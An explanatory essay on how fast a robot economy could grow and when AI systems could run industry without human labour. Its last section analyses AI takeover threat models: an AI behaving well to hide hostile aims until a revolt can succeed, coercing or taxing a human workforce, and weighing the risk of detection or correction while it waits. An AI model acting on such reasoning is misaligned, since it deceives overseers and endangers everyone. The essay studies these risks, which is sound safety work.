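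The survey asked the economists to suppose that AI would become this capable, so doubts about that can't fully explain their answers. In their comments, some argued that shortages of chips and energy would limit growth, that factories and data centres take years to build, and that businesses adopt new tools slowly. Others noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Some of the gap may also come from the difference between GDP and physical output. But in the rapid scenario, capable robots arrive twenty years before 2050, which is long enough to build many chip plants and retrain many people. The bottlenecks therefore explain a slow start better than they explain growth of 3.5% two decades later.

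## How much faster could later doublings be?

The one-year doubling time assumes that robots take over every job in the 2017 economy and that production methods otherwise stay the same. Binder considers this too cautious, because firms chose those methods to suit human workers, high wages and low interest rates. In the third part of the series, published in May 2026, Binder estimates that an economy free to choose among known methods could double every four to eight months (a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year). New technology could shorten the doubling time further, but there is much less evidence for how far.

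### Better use of known methods

Firms need much of what they buy only because people work there. A mining company rents offices, pays for lunches, runs a payroll system and puts cabs on its excavators. Binder removes offices and personnel services from the tables and cuts 10% from the cost of vehicles and process buildings to account for things like cabs, toilets and car parks. Growth rises from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, so doubling takes about nine months instead of twelve. The starting figure is 0.68 because Binder now gives each industry its own construction lag. Binder trusts this change most, although the share of legal and accounting work that firms could drop is a crude guess.

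AI managers could also run ordinary plants more like the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close only a third of this gap, because the rest reflects prices, location and measurement error. Half of the resulting gain is saved labour, which is worth little once labour is cheap. The other half cuts the use of capital and materials by about 5%, which would raise growth modestly in the earlier one-industry example, from 0.47 to 0.52.

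Cheaper, shorter-lived machines could matter more. Suppose one machine costs $100 and loses a thirtieth of its value each year, while another does the same work but costs $70 and loses a tenth. Owning a machine for a year costs roughly its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate of wear. At 5% interest, that is $8.30 for the durable machine and $10.50 for the cheap one. In an economy growing at 0.8 a year, money spent on a machine could have grown at that rate elsewhere, so the yearly cost is $83 for the durable machine and $63 for the cheap one.

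Binder estimates that redesigning equipment and buildings this way could raise the growth rate by up to about 0.17, with roughly half of that coming from buildings. The limits on how much cheaper each item could get are Claude's guesses and aren't based on measurements. Some items, such as foundations, leave little room for savings because they still have to carry their load.

The remaining change is to use more labour and less machinery. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage, so a factory could save on elaborate equipment by using more robots with simpler tools. In the model, half of all industries cut their machinery per unit of output by more than half. Binder warns against taking these figures too seriously, because economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, not to a collapse.

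All four changes together give a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41. By subtraction, about half of the gain beyond 0.88 probably comes from the shift towards labour, which is one of the less certain assumptions, and from its interaction with the other changes.

### Going back to older factories

American history provides a separate test of that assumption. Binder repeats the growth calculation with input-output tables going back to 1947 and finds that, if labour were free, the maximum growth rate would have more than halved since then. Firms spent those decades replacing workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. In Binder's example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and less machinery would suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers.

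For each of 97 comparable goods, Binder's model then uses the cheapest production method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Each method requires all its original inputs, so a 1972 aluminium smelter needs 1972 construction and 1972 law firms. Robots and computers always use 2017 methods. The model tends to use the oldest tables for heavy industrial materials and the 1987 table for most machinery.

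| Methods available | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without offices and other human needs | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, plus better management, cheaper machines and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6 months |
| Old methods for the most comparable goods, without human needs | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Old methods for all 97 goods, without human needs, plus better management and cheaper machines | 1.69–1.84 | 5 months |

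The rate of 1.12 is the most convincing of the faster rates. It comes from comparing goods by physical quantity, such as tons or kilowatt-hours, and otherwise making only the change Binder trusts most. A ton of 1947 metal may not be good enough for every modern use, though. The fastest rates depend on comparing many goods by their inflation-adjusted value, which is less reliable, and on assuming that the gap between average and excellent plants was as large in 1947 as it is now. The better-supported results are therefore near the slow end of Binder's range, with doublings every seven to nine months.

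All these rates assume full reinvestment. With the saving formula from Binder's main case, growth rates of 1 to 2 a year fall to about 0.6 to 1.3, or a doubling every 6 to 14 months. Binder also did not recalculate the effect of scarcer resources. A switch to today's solar panels could cancel the whole gain.

### Why delays matter more as growth speeds up

By the earlier lag formula, an economy that would grow at rate a without delays grows only at rate g if new capital takes L years to start working:

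g = a × e^(−gL)

If the delay is much shorter than the doubling time, g is close to a. As growth speeds up, each improvement in a helps less. With a three-month delay, raising a from 1 to 4 increases g from 0.82 to 2.3. Quadrupling a again, to 16, increases g only to 4.8, a doubling time of about seven and a half weeks.

The same thing happens in Binder's full model. Construction lags cut growth by about 14% under 2017 methods, from 0.79 to 0.68. Once offices and other human needs are gone, lags cut it by about 23%, from 1.15 to 0.88.

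If mines take three years to build, for example, the economy could still double every year by starting more of them early, as with slow-building chip plants. Each three-year cycle would need eight times as many mines as the one before. But if robots doubled every month, the economy would grow 69-billion-fold in three years, and nobody could start that many mines in advance. Growth that fast would require mines that take weeks to build, or some way to do without new ones.

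Binder's lags already assume a lot of progress. They include no time for permits and assume that robot crews work day and night at the fastest speeds anyone has demonstrated, though concrete still has to cure. They also leave out queues, so a power transformer takes only about three months to manufacture, even if buyers now wait years for one. The lags therefore fit later doublings better than the first few.

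### Learning by building robots

Binder expects the assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, as AI minds come to vastly outnumber human ones. To estimate how much new technology could speed up growth, Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves, which show how a product's cost falls as producers make more of it. They assume that halving the cost of making robots doubles the growth rate, because the same factories can then produce twice as many.

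Their note collects estimates of how many times cumulative production has to double before cost halves:

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots (ARK Invest, which gives no raw data) | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If n is the number of doublings needed, and cumulative output has multiplied by M, the doubling time T falls from its starting value T₀ to:

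T = T₀ × M^(−1/n)

Suppose factories have made a million robots, the next doubling takes a year, and n is 3. Each doubling then takes about 79% as long as the one before:

| Robots made so far | Time the next doubling takes | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 months | 0 |
| 8 million | 6 months | 2.4 |
| 64 million | 3 months | 3.6 |
| 512 million | 6–7 weeks | 4.2 |
| 4.1 billion | 3 weeks | 4.5 |

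In this example, a thousandfold increase takes 4.4 years instead of the ten it would take at a constant doubling time. The first three doublings take up more than half of that. The thousandfold increase would take 5.8 years if n were 5, and about seven and a half if n were 10. Even fairly slow learning would save several years, but the first few doublings would still take years.

### Where the extrapolation leaves the data

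Forethought extends the curve until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If each robot needs 100 watts, like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them, a billion times the 100,000 humanoids Forethought starts with. If the doubling time starts at one year, it falls to a few days with an n of 5, a few hours with an n of 3, and less than a second with an n of 1. Robots can't be assembled that quickly, so the curve must stop well before then, but the data don't show where.

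Davidson and Hadshar add that the calculation covers only robots, and that factories or infrastructure could improve more slowly and limit overall growth. Judging by their own table, this could be a serious problem. If robots halved in cost with every doubling but some essential chemical took ten doublings to do so, the chemical plants would soon account for most of the work of expansion.

Falling costs also don't guarantee faster self-reproduction. American industry gained much experience between 1947 and 2017, yet in Binder's calculation its maximum growth rate more than halved. Jones and Tonetti find that the productivity of capital has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of labour and general efficiency combined. Both can be true if firms used better machines to take over more human work rather than to use less machinery. A robot economy would have much stronger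 reasons to economise on capital, so its maximum growth rate might improve, but the historical cost curves don't measure that.

Learning also takes time. The estimate for the whole economy is based on research spending instead of units produced, so Davidson and Hadshar have to assume that robot research doubles along with the robots. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Economics of AI*, Trammell argues that adding engineers can speed up improvements to an assembly line only so far, because there is a limit to what any number of them can achieve in five minutes. A test that takes a month can't guide several rounds of redesign within that month, however many robots exist.

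A Forethought reader argued that a superintelligence would learn more from each robot and so move down a steeper learning curve. An author replied that this would probably give a one-time gain. If it learned ten times as much per robot, the doubling time might fall to one month at 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, and the old pattern would then resume. The reader also pointed to firewood, whose price probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years until people mechanised logging. The author agreed that learning can plateau until research produces a new approach. Such plateaus make a smooth curve over 30 doublings hard to defend, but sudden jumps remain possible.

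The first few steps of the curve are much easier to believe. Doubling times of a few months would need only a moderate fall in costs and construction speeds like those Binder already assumes. Doubling in weeks would need factories and mines very different from today's.

### Would smaller machines copy themselves faster?

Forethought bases its estimate of the ultimate speed limit more on biology than on cost curves. It expects nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build a wide range of products, to replace robots. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks under good conditions, and fruit flies in days, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that robot doublings could eventually take days or weeks. They first called this an upper bound on speed, but one of them later accepted that it could be wrong in either direction, because engineers might outdo evolution, or something as simple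 as a fruit fly might be unable to rebuild an economy.

Another reader objected that growth is easier for animals than for factories, because animals eat compounds that other organisms have already made. The reader estimated that making a kilogram of industrial equipment takes about 100 megajoules, while the equipment handles only 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. At that rate, equipment would take four months to three years to process the energy needed to replace itself. Doubling every week would require about 115 watts per kilogram. The thin solar film in *The AI Industrial Explosion* delivers about 400, so this isn't impossible, but every other heavy part of the economy would need a similar improvement. Duckweed doesn't have to smelt metal, but it is a better precedent than a fruit fly because it grows from water, air and dissolved minerals. It can double in one and a half to four and a half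 days.

Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, proposes a less exotic way to exploit small size. The design is a metal box a metre across, weighing about 50 kilograms and containing a small robot, a lathe, a milling machine and other tools at a fifth of their normal scale. Carl Feynman, an engineer, estimates that one machinist could build all the equipment in a full-sized machine shop in about a year. If tools move at the same speed, a cut one-fifth as long takes a fifth of the time. The robot also works four times as many hours as a person, but takes twice as long over each job because it is clumsy:

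52 weeks × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 ≈ 5 weeks

Feynman raised this estimate in a comment on Binder's third article. After a year, one small box would become about a thousand, weighing 50 tons in total, while one full-sized robotic shop would become four, weighing 25 tons in total. After two years, the boxes would weigh 50,000 tons and the shops 100 tons. The small machines could then build larger ones, so tiny products would not be a lasting problem.

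The estimate depends heavily on the first figure. Another commenter guessed that copying a machine shop would take about five years, even excluding the parts it can't make itself. With that figure, the miniature version would take six months.

Some equipment also shrinks badly. Feynman notes that a small machine needs relatively larger electric motors, and that ovens scale badly because a small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly. Feynman therefore expects one full-sized steel mill to supply about 15,000 boxes. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of such designs, describes a weaker link between size and speed, with replication time rising as the fourth root of mass. A machine 125 times lighter would then copy itself about 3.3 times faster, not five times. Scaling from a 20-kilogram design in the survey that takes about four and a half months, a 50-kilogram machine would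 need almost six months. The trend is very loose, though, as the survey includes a 100-ton lunar factory that copies itself in a year and a 443-ton design that takes 54 years.

The bigger weakness is that the box has to buy some of its inputs. Each copy needs steel castings and about a kilogram of electronics, lubricant and other supplies. These supplies are a small share of the weight but, as one of Feynman's readers objected, may account for most of the effort. A billion boxes would need a billion sets of electronics and, at 3 kilowatts each, would draw 3 terawatts, about six times average US electricity generation. The five-week figure therefore applies to one metalworking stage, not to a whole economy. Small machine shops could make metal parts much faster, but the supply of chips, steel mills and power would still limit how fast the whole system could grow.

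## What would it take for AI systems to need no human labour?

Feynman's metal box might copy itself every five weeks, but it can't make its own electronics, so the copying would stop if its suppliers closed. The doubling times in the growth models measure only how fast an industrial system grows, which is a separate question from whether it makes everything it needs.

Suppose machines take over every job in making chips, power and robots except two: repairing the machines that print chips, and joining high-voltage cables. At first 50,000 people do this work. If output grows twentyfold and the work grows in proportion, it will take a million people, about one in every 3,000 of the world's workers. Companies could train that many, so growth would not have to slow down. But if those people stopped working, the chip plants would close one after another as their machines broke. Binder's one-in-twenty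 argument relies on people moving into the few jobs that remain. Their move helps growth, but the system still depends on their labour.

Planners have long aimed for factories of this kind. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a study, backed by the Japanese government in the 1970s, of a factory that ten people would run around the clock instead of about 750. Those 750 workers could run about 75 such factories, but each factory would still need ten people.

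A system can also be independent without growing. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models robots as a population and includes a case where they replace themselves with no outside help but their numbers level off.

### How much of itself a factory can make

Closure is the share of its own inputs that a self-copying system can make. In the classic study of closure, begun in the summer of 1980, a NASA team designed a factory for the Moon. The team's report, *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), proposes landing a 100-ton "seed" of mining robots, chemical plants, workshops and solar cells. The seed would make another 100 tons of its own components each year from lunar soil.

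Such a factory needs closure in matter, energy and information, which means it has to make all its parts, generate enough power, and control every process itself. A factory that makes every part but takes instructions from Earth still lacks closure in information.

The NASA team turned this into a checklist. The factory must be able to mine, refine, machine, assemble, transport, inspect, store and repair everything it consists of, and its computers and power plant must be able to run it all. It must also do enough of each task, and do it fast enough. Filling each gap takes another machine, which may contain parts that the factory can't make either.

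The list of required parts ends only if making each part adds, on average, fewer than one new part to it. If each part adds an average of m new parts, the final list is 1/(1 − m) times as long as the original, so it doubles at m = 0.5 and grows tenfold at m = 0.9. The list can end, because the world's machines, with people operating them, already make all the world's machines. Nobody knows how much smaller a complete set of machines could be.

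Most designs still need some parts from outside. Early designs for space manufacturing reached 90–96% closure and relied on Earth for the remaining "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) concludes that a probe could in theory copy all its systems, but the probe it describes still carries circuits, power cables and other electrical parts from Earth. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues consider nearly full closure vastly easier than full closure, because making chips takes heavy and expensive equipment (*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, 2016).

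Percentages by weight make these designs look more independent than they are. A factory that makes 99% of its own weight may be unable to produce one working robot. As the physicist Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, points out, structural material can't replace a missing sensor or catalyst. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) suggests comparing the complexity of the whole machine with that of the parts it receives. By that measure, a robot that assembles copies of itself from modules containing microprocessors does little of the work of replication. (The NASA team's extreme example was a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished.)

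The weight of the parts that must be imported also grows with the factory. If a 100-ton lunar factory imports 5% of the weight it adds, its first doubling takes 5 tons of imports and its eleventh takes more than 5,000. Metzger and colleagues calculate that launching even tiny computer chips would become too expensive within a few decades, so the Moon would need its own chipmaking machines.

On Earth, a robot factory can buy its chips from a nearby plant. Companies are therefore under much less pressure to make robot production fully self-sufficient, and they could run a very fast-growing robot economy for years without doing so.

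### Surviving, maintaining and expanding

A system that failed Cotra's test, because it couldn't keep copying itself without people, might still run for years on existing equipment. It might even maintain that equipment without being able to add to it.

| | Surviving for a while | Maintaining | Expanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Keep existing plants and lines running | Replace worn-out panels, turbines and transformers | Build more power stations |
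| Chips | Move work to chips that still function | Make chips as fast as old ones fail | Build more chip plants and the machines inside them |
| Mines | Use stockpiles and scrap | Replace material that recycling loses | Open new mines, often with poorer ore |
| Transport | Use existing trucks and ships | Mend roads and replace vehicles | Connect new sites |
| Repair | Use spares and strip idle machines | Make spare parts and tools | Add repair capacity as the system grows |
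| Robots | Rebuild broken robots from parts | Replace robots as they wear out | Make robots faster than they wear out |

The time an item in short supply will last is its usable stock divided by the yearly shortfall. The whole system lasts only until the first essential item runs out, as Turyshev explains for settlements in space.

AI Impacts gives the lifetime of the graphics processors that run AI as about 5–7 years, but some might last much longer. If a sixth of the remaining chips failed each year, about 1% would still work after 25 years. AI systems that could manage with so few chips would have those 25 years to learn to make new ones. Electricity could fail much sooner, since a grid without fuel deliveries or repair crews might stop within weeks or months. A small group of AI systems running on solar panels and batteries could avoid that problem, but they would still need enough working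 robots to repair everything else.

Maintenance means making chips as fast as they fail, which in this example is about 17% of the stock each year. Doubling the stock every year takes five times as much production, about 86% of the current stock per year, because it requires continuous growth of 69% a year in addition to the 17% for replacements.

Wear can also limit how large a settlement grows. In one of Turyshev's examples, a settlement that adds 3,000 tonnes of equipment a year takes about 13 years to reach its target size, compared with 9 if nothing wore out. At 1,000 tonnes a year it never reaches the target, because before then equipment is wearing out as fast as it is added.

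### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks AI systems are more likely than not to become independent of human labour within ten years, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might happen within five. Lee thinks the chance of it happening within twenty years is less than 10%, and his median estimate is fifty years. He also sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Their conversation in 2026 was largely about unwritten know-how, chip plants and physical jobs scattered around the world.

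**Know-how.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. AI Impacts similarly notes that engineers pass on much of this knowledge through apprenticeship and that other organisations have struggled to copy it. Robots with good hands would not be able to run a chip plant without this knowledge, just as most people can't.

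Cotra replies that companies could train AI systems on this work while the experts are still there, because automating it would be profitable. Cotra also suggests that AI systems might become such good learners that they could start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee's example is therefore stronger as a warning about losing the experts suddenly than as a reason to expect independence to take fifty years. If machines learn alongside people for a decade, the knowledge never has to be rebuilt from nothing. But somebody still has to collect it, and the AI systems have to show that they can use it when something unexpected breaks.

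**Chip plants.** Lee doubts that removing the people from a chip plant would make it run much faster. He expects machines already do most of the routine work and people are there mainly to fix things. Cotra answers that the large profits would come from building more plants. AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures many of their chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, adds that American efforts to build domestic plants have run short of trained workers. Cotra seems right that the incentive is strong, but ASML's machines are also in short supply, so a chipmaker that replaced its own staff with machines would still have to wait for equipment.

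**Scattered jobs.** In Understanding AI, Lee wrote that few if any robots have the agility and dexterity to repair overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables. In the conversation he added mining, logging and work in crawl spaces. Robots might do 99% of such a job, but somebody has to be on site for the rest. Collier raised the related problem that a company has a clear reason to automate a chip plant but less reason to automate every obscure supplier further up the supply chain.

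Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of these jobs together. She compares them with office work, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately before a single kind of AI learned to code, converse and write essays from very broad training. The comparison gives her view some support, but that AI was trained on existing text, and much of the data on physical work has yet to be collected. An economy that only had to sustain AI systems could also skip many of Lee's jobs, such as connecting homes to the internet, but it would still need power lines and mines.

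These arguments don't fully explain either forecast. The 10–20 years that Lee allows for mass-producing a good humanoid prototype make up less than half of his fifty-year forecast. The rest has to come from waiting for the prototype and from the jobs that robots still can't do. Cotra's ten years leave little time for a slow build-out. If humanoid production kept doubling every seven months, as it roughly has in 2026, it could rise from about 54,000 a year to 55 million in six years. That would fit her forecast only if growth held up at volumes where Epoch AI expects it to slow, and if the robots were good enough early on. Cotra also allows for a route that needs few ordinary robots, in which superintelligent AI designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such machines could take decades to develop.

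### What each would watch for

Over the next two to three years, Cotra would track the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids produced. She also wants to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million, which would help show whether the obstacle is that nobody knows how or that it isn't profitable. If general-purpose robot software stopped improving, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

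Lee would look at the number of humanoids, what they can do, and especially what they cost to buy and repair. A rapid rise in their numbers would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if the robots were not amazing. The recent surge in humanoid shipments is weak evidence for Cotra's view until the robots do sustained work that people would otherwise have to do.

If companies automated chip plants and power stations with specialised machines but made few humanoids, Cotra would see machines taking over more of the work, while Lee would see evidence that people were keeping an essential role by doing the tasks the machines didn't cover.

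Both would learn a lot from the project Cotra proposes, which would map everything that goes into producing and running AI and count the people and robots at each step. The number of people the system still needed would be a much better measure of its independence than robot sales.

### From millions of people to none

Cotra and Lee also discuss weaker milestones, in which AI systems still need people, but fewer of them and with less knowledge. In one, the people who remain do only unskilled physical work under AI direction. Lee thinks this would become technically possible a decade or more before full independence, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

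Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI systems would need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do most of the work, with only thousands of people doing the rest. Lee thinks AI systems would need tens of millions of people, because the work left for people would be spread over so many places and products. For comparison, 1% of the world's workforce is more than 30 million people, although an economy that served only AI systems would need less work. Cotra's guess for today is also tens of millions, and neither estimate is based on a calculation.

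Lee argues that if a thousand human bodies were enough, the AI systems could replace them with robots that broke down every week and simply keep repairing them. This is a good point about simple labour that anyone could do. It would not apply if the thousand people were specialists whose skills no robot had learned. The number of people therefore says little without knowing how hard they would be to replace, either with robots or with other people. (The number also matters for takeover, because AI systems could more easily recruit or coerce a few thousand people than tens of millions.)

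In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra defines milestones by asking what would happen to output if people stopped working. In every major sector today, it would fall to zero, because machines such as tractors still need people to operate them. At "adequacy", machines could produce at least something without people. At "parity", removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, because working with them would reduce output by more than they added.

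Adequacy in producing AI would not guarantee independence. In the earlier example, each year chip production equals 86% of the stock and 17% of the stock wears out. If losing the people cut production by 90%, the plants would replace only about half of the chips that failed, and the AI population would eventually shrink. The plants could lose up to about 80% of their output and still keep the stock steady. A system that had been growing quickly could therefore become much less productive without people and still survive, but only if the loss was spread fairly evenly, because high output elsewhere would not make up for an essential part that stopped completely.

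It may be hard to tell when AI systems reach any of these points. Cotra expects a period when many robots are at work, people still do odd jobs throughout the system, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. Companies have little reason to test this by operating without them.

### How small could an independent system be?

There is no good estimate of the smallest industrial system that could maintain itself without people. Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that the minimum size "remains unknown", and the later designs don't settle it.

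The lunar factory's mass was set at 100 tons partly for convenience. That was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and it fell between estimates of 15–107 tons for partly self-copying factories and 433 tons for a self-copying interstellar probe. Freitas and Zachary describe the figures for the lunar factory's components as crude. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) uses the term "seed mass" for the mass of the smallest factory that can make all the parts and machines for its own growth. But the factory it proposes makes almost all of its parts, not all of them, and isn't fully autonomous.

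Metzger and colleagues model a lunar factory that comes closer to a complete industry by starting with crude products and improving over several generations. It makes its own chips only near the end. The final industry weighs 156 tons and has 60 humanoid robots. In a version with faster manufacturing, it weighs up to 40,000 tons, more than 250 times as much, and has as many as 100,000 robots. The researchers call the model very rough, and they assume that robots will eventually build chipmaking machines as easily as people do.

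Chips are probably the hardest part to shrink. A small system could make older, simpler chips, perhaps with machines that draw circuits using a beam of electrons. These are much slower than ASML's machines but may be easier to build. The system would then need more chips and more power to run the same AI. Using fewer chemical elements would also help. The NASA team calculated that a factory built from 18 elements would need 45 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of product, while one using 84 would need nearly 3,000. Earth's ores are far richer, so using more elements would add less to the amount of raw material needed here, but a system designed to be simple could still be much smaller than today's economy.

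The number of robots needed for independence is uncertain, and it affects the timing as much as the doubling time does. If independence took a million robots instead of 100 million, the build-out could stop 6.6 doublings earlier. That is nearly seven years if robots doubled every year, and about thirteen if they doubled every two.

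## Would an AI takeover have to wait for industrial independence?

An AI system might take control long before industrial independence, because people could still run power stations and chip plants under its rule. But if it wanted to survive, it could not safely kill everyone until machines could do all the work that keeps it running.

Michael Vermeer, who led a RAND study of what human extinction would require, lists four conditions in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, get people to help and hide its actions for long enough, and keep operating without human support. The last condition applies even to an AI that had no need to survive afterwards, because some people would survive the collapse of society and the AI would have to keep operating to reach them.

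An AI takeover would not have to involve killing everyone. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, counts humanity as defeated if AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Of these, only killing removes the workforce. A second post from AI Impacts calls eradicating humanity a "pretty wild corner case" of how more capable agents might get their way.

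Extinction could also come long after a takeover, as it does in AI 2027. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI in control would not need to hurry, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. It could build the robots it needed after taking power. If that is right, slow robot production would delay extinction but would not prevent the loss of control.

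### Reasons to wait

AI Impacts makes the strongest case for waiting, arguing that killing all humans would be suicide for the AI. People run the grid and make replacement chips, so an AI that killed them would depend on skills it had never tested. It could practise first, but an AI learning to run chip plants would be much easier to notice than a hidden aim. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals. An AI without them would care less about surviving, but it would also have less reason to seek power.

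*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that an AI's dependence on human industry is dangerous to it during a conflict as well as afterwards. An AI running in a few data centres needs constant electricity, while people can live through a blackout.

The post also argues that waiting is dangerous, since other countries might attack a visible robot economy before it was complete. In its scenario, an AI secretly controls one country and builds up industry there until it is comparable to the whole world economy. The post gives a rough guess of about a year for building the infrastructure. Binder's estimates imply a much longer time. A country with a quarter of world output would need two doublings to match today's world economy, which would take about six and a half years with half of GDP invested and six-month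 lags.

An AI could avoid some of this danger by letting companies build most of the robots for their own commercial reasons. Karnofsky expects AI systems with hostile aims to behave well most of the time while their numbers and responsibilities grow, much as would-be revolutionaries hold off until a revolt has a real chance of success. An AI that was confident of keeping both its aims and its position would therefore have a good reason to wait.

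### Keeping people at work

An AI that took control early would still need people to maintain its power supply, chips and factories. Karnofsky explains how AI systems might gain control without robots, but he says less about the workforce they would need afterward.

Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. If the copies coordinated, they could earn money, do research and recruit human allies, who would own property for them. Karnofsky thinks this would be enough to threaten civilisation even if no copy were smarter than a person.

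People might then keep working because their jobs and wages continued. Most workers already take instructions from managers they did not choose, and they might not know who was ultimately in charge. Workers directed by AI could also make up for some missing expertise.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that a powerful AI with no concern for people could still have a selfish reason to keep them productive. In one version of the model, people can neither punish the AI nor escape. The AI can take everything they have now, or tax them moderately every year. Let S be what it gains in the first year by taking everything, s what it can take in each later year from people with little reason to produce, and T its yearly income from taxation. Taxation is better if:

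δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Here δ is the value the AI places on next year's income relative to this year's. Suppose taking everything yields 10 units in the first year and 2 a year afterwards, while taxation yields 5 every year. The right-hand side is 5/8, so the AI would choose taxation if it valued next year's income at more than 62.5% of this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

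The model gives a good reason to doubt that a dominant AI would immediately destroy a workforce it depended on, but that reason holds only while people are worth keeping. Thompson argues that people would keep a comparative advantage in simple work even if AI were better at everything, because the AI's time would be more valuable elsewhere. But their work might not be worth the land, food and energy they used. Once robots could do the same work with fewer resources, the AI would lose little by taking everything. Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI would not need human inputs, and suggests that people might still pay it to limit the damage it caused. To do that, they would need to own something the AI wanted but couldn't just take.

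The main objection to a directed workforce is that people might refuse. AI Impacts argues that controlling everyone with the relevant skills would be much harder than winning over a small group, because people with those skills are spread across the world and have different beliefs. Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI systems would need, and the objection is much stronger if the number is tens of millions than if it is only thousands.

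Fast growth would help AI systems cope with resistance. In the earlier example, where a sixth of all chips fail each year, an industry whose chip stock doubles every year could lose about 80% of its production and still replace the chips that failed. If the stock doubled only every ten years, the industry could lose 29%. Widespread refusal to work would therefore be a stronger threat in a slow-growing economy, unless people in the most critical jobs all refused at once.

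### Rebuilding from surviving equipment

An AI might also risk losing most of the human workforce before it was ready to replace them. It wouldn't need to make chips immediately if existing ones lasted long enough for it to learn how. Fuel, spare parts and materials that people would otherwise have used could keep a much smaller system running for a while. One reader of the AI Impacts post argued that it exaggerated the AI's difficulties because it lacked a careful analysis of how an AI might solve them.

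The doubling time matters here because the robots have to multiply before the chips fail. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 working robots and ten million AI chips remain, and that a minimal independent industry needs a million robots, which is ten doublings away. At Binder's central estimate of one eight-chip server for every 30 robots, a million robots would need about 270,000 chips. If a sixth of the chips fail each year:

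| Robot doubling time | Years to reach a million robots | Chips still working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 1.6 million |
| 2 years | 20 | 260,000 |
| 3 years | 30 | 42,000 |

With one-year doublings there are more than enough chips to run the robots, but with two-year doublings there are slightly too few, even if the chips are used for nothing else. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, a million robots would need 27 million chips, more than existed at the start.

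Even the two-year rate may be too optimistic for robots working from salvage. Each repair wears out tools and uses up spares, and a robot built from old parts may be less precise than the robot that built it, so the first doubling might never happen. The experts who knew how to run the chip plants would also be gone, and the conflict itself might have destroyed equipment the AI needed. An AI would have little reason to take such a risk if it could safely wait, but it might take it if it expected to be shut down next month.

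### Technology that bypasses ordinary industry

An AI might not need millions of robots if it could develop very small machines that copied themselves from common materials. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* explains why arguments about extinction so often include this idea. Such machines could spread quickly and operate without human workers, and people might not notice them until it was too late to respond. The AI could also run on them, so it would no longer depend on data centres.

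The same post points out that many people think both superintelligence and this kind of nanotechnology are unlikely, and that the combination must be less likely still. The two are not independent, because a superintelligence would be much better at inventing the machines. If each had a 30% chance, the chance of both would therefore be higher than the 9% that independence would imply.

A more practical objection is that somebody has to build the first one. An AI could do a lot of design work on a computer, but it would still need laboratories, materials and experiments, and at first it would need people or ordinary robots to handle them. Nobody knows how long that would take. Lee guesses decades, while Cotra thinks this route could come before ordinary robots, but both are judging research that has no close precedent.

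If such machines doubled in days, their doubling time would barely affect an AI's decision to wait, because ten doublings would take weeks, while inventing the machines might take months or decades. This possibility makes robot doubling times a less reliable guide to the earliest date of a takeover, but it doesn't provide another date.

### What waiting would cost

While an AI waits, people might detect or correct its aims, or a rival might overtake it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these risks add up to a constant chance h each year. If independence requires a starting delay of D years and then n doublings of T years each, the chance of getting through the whole wait is:

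(1 − h)^(D + nT)

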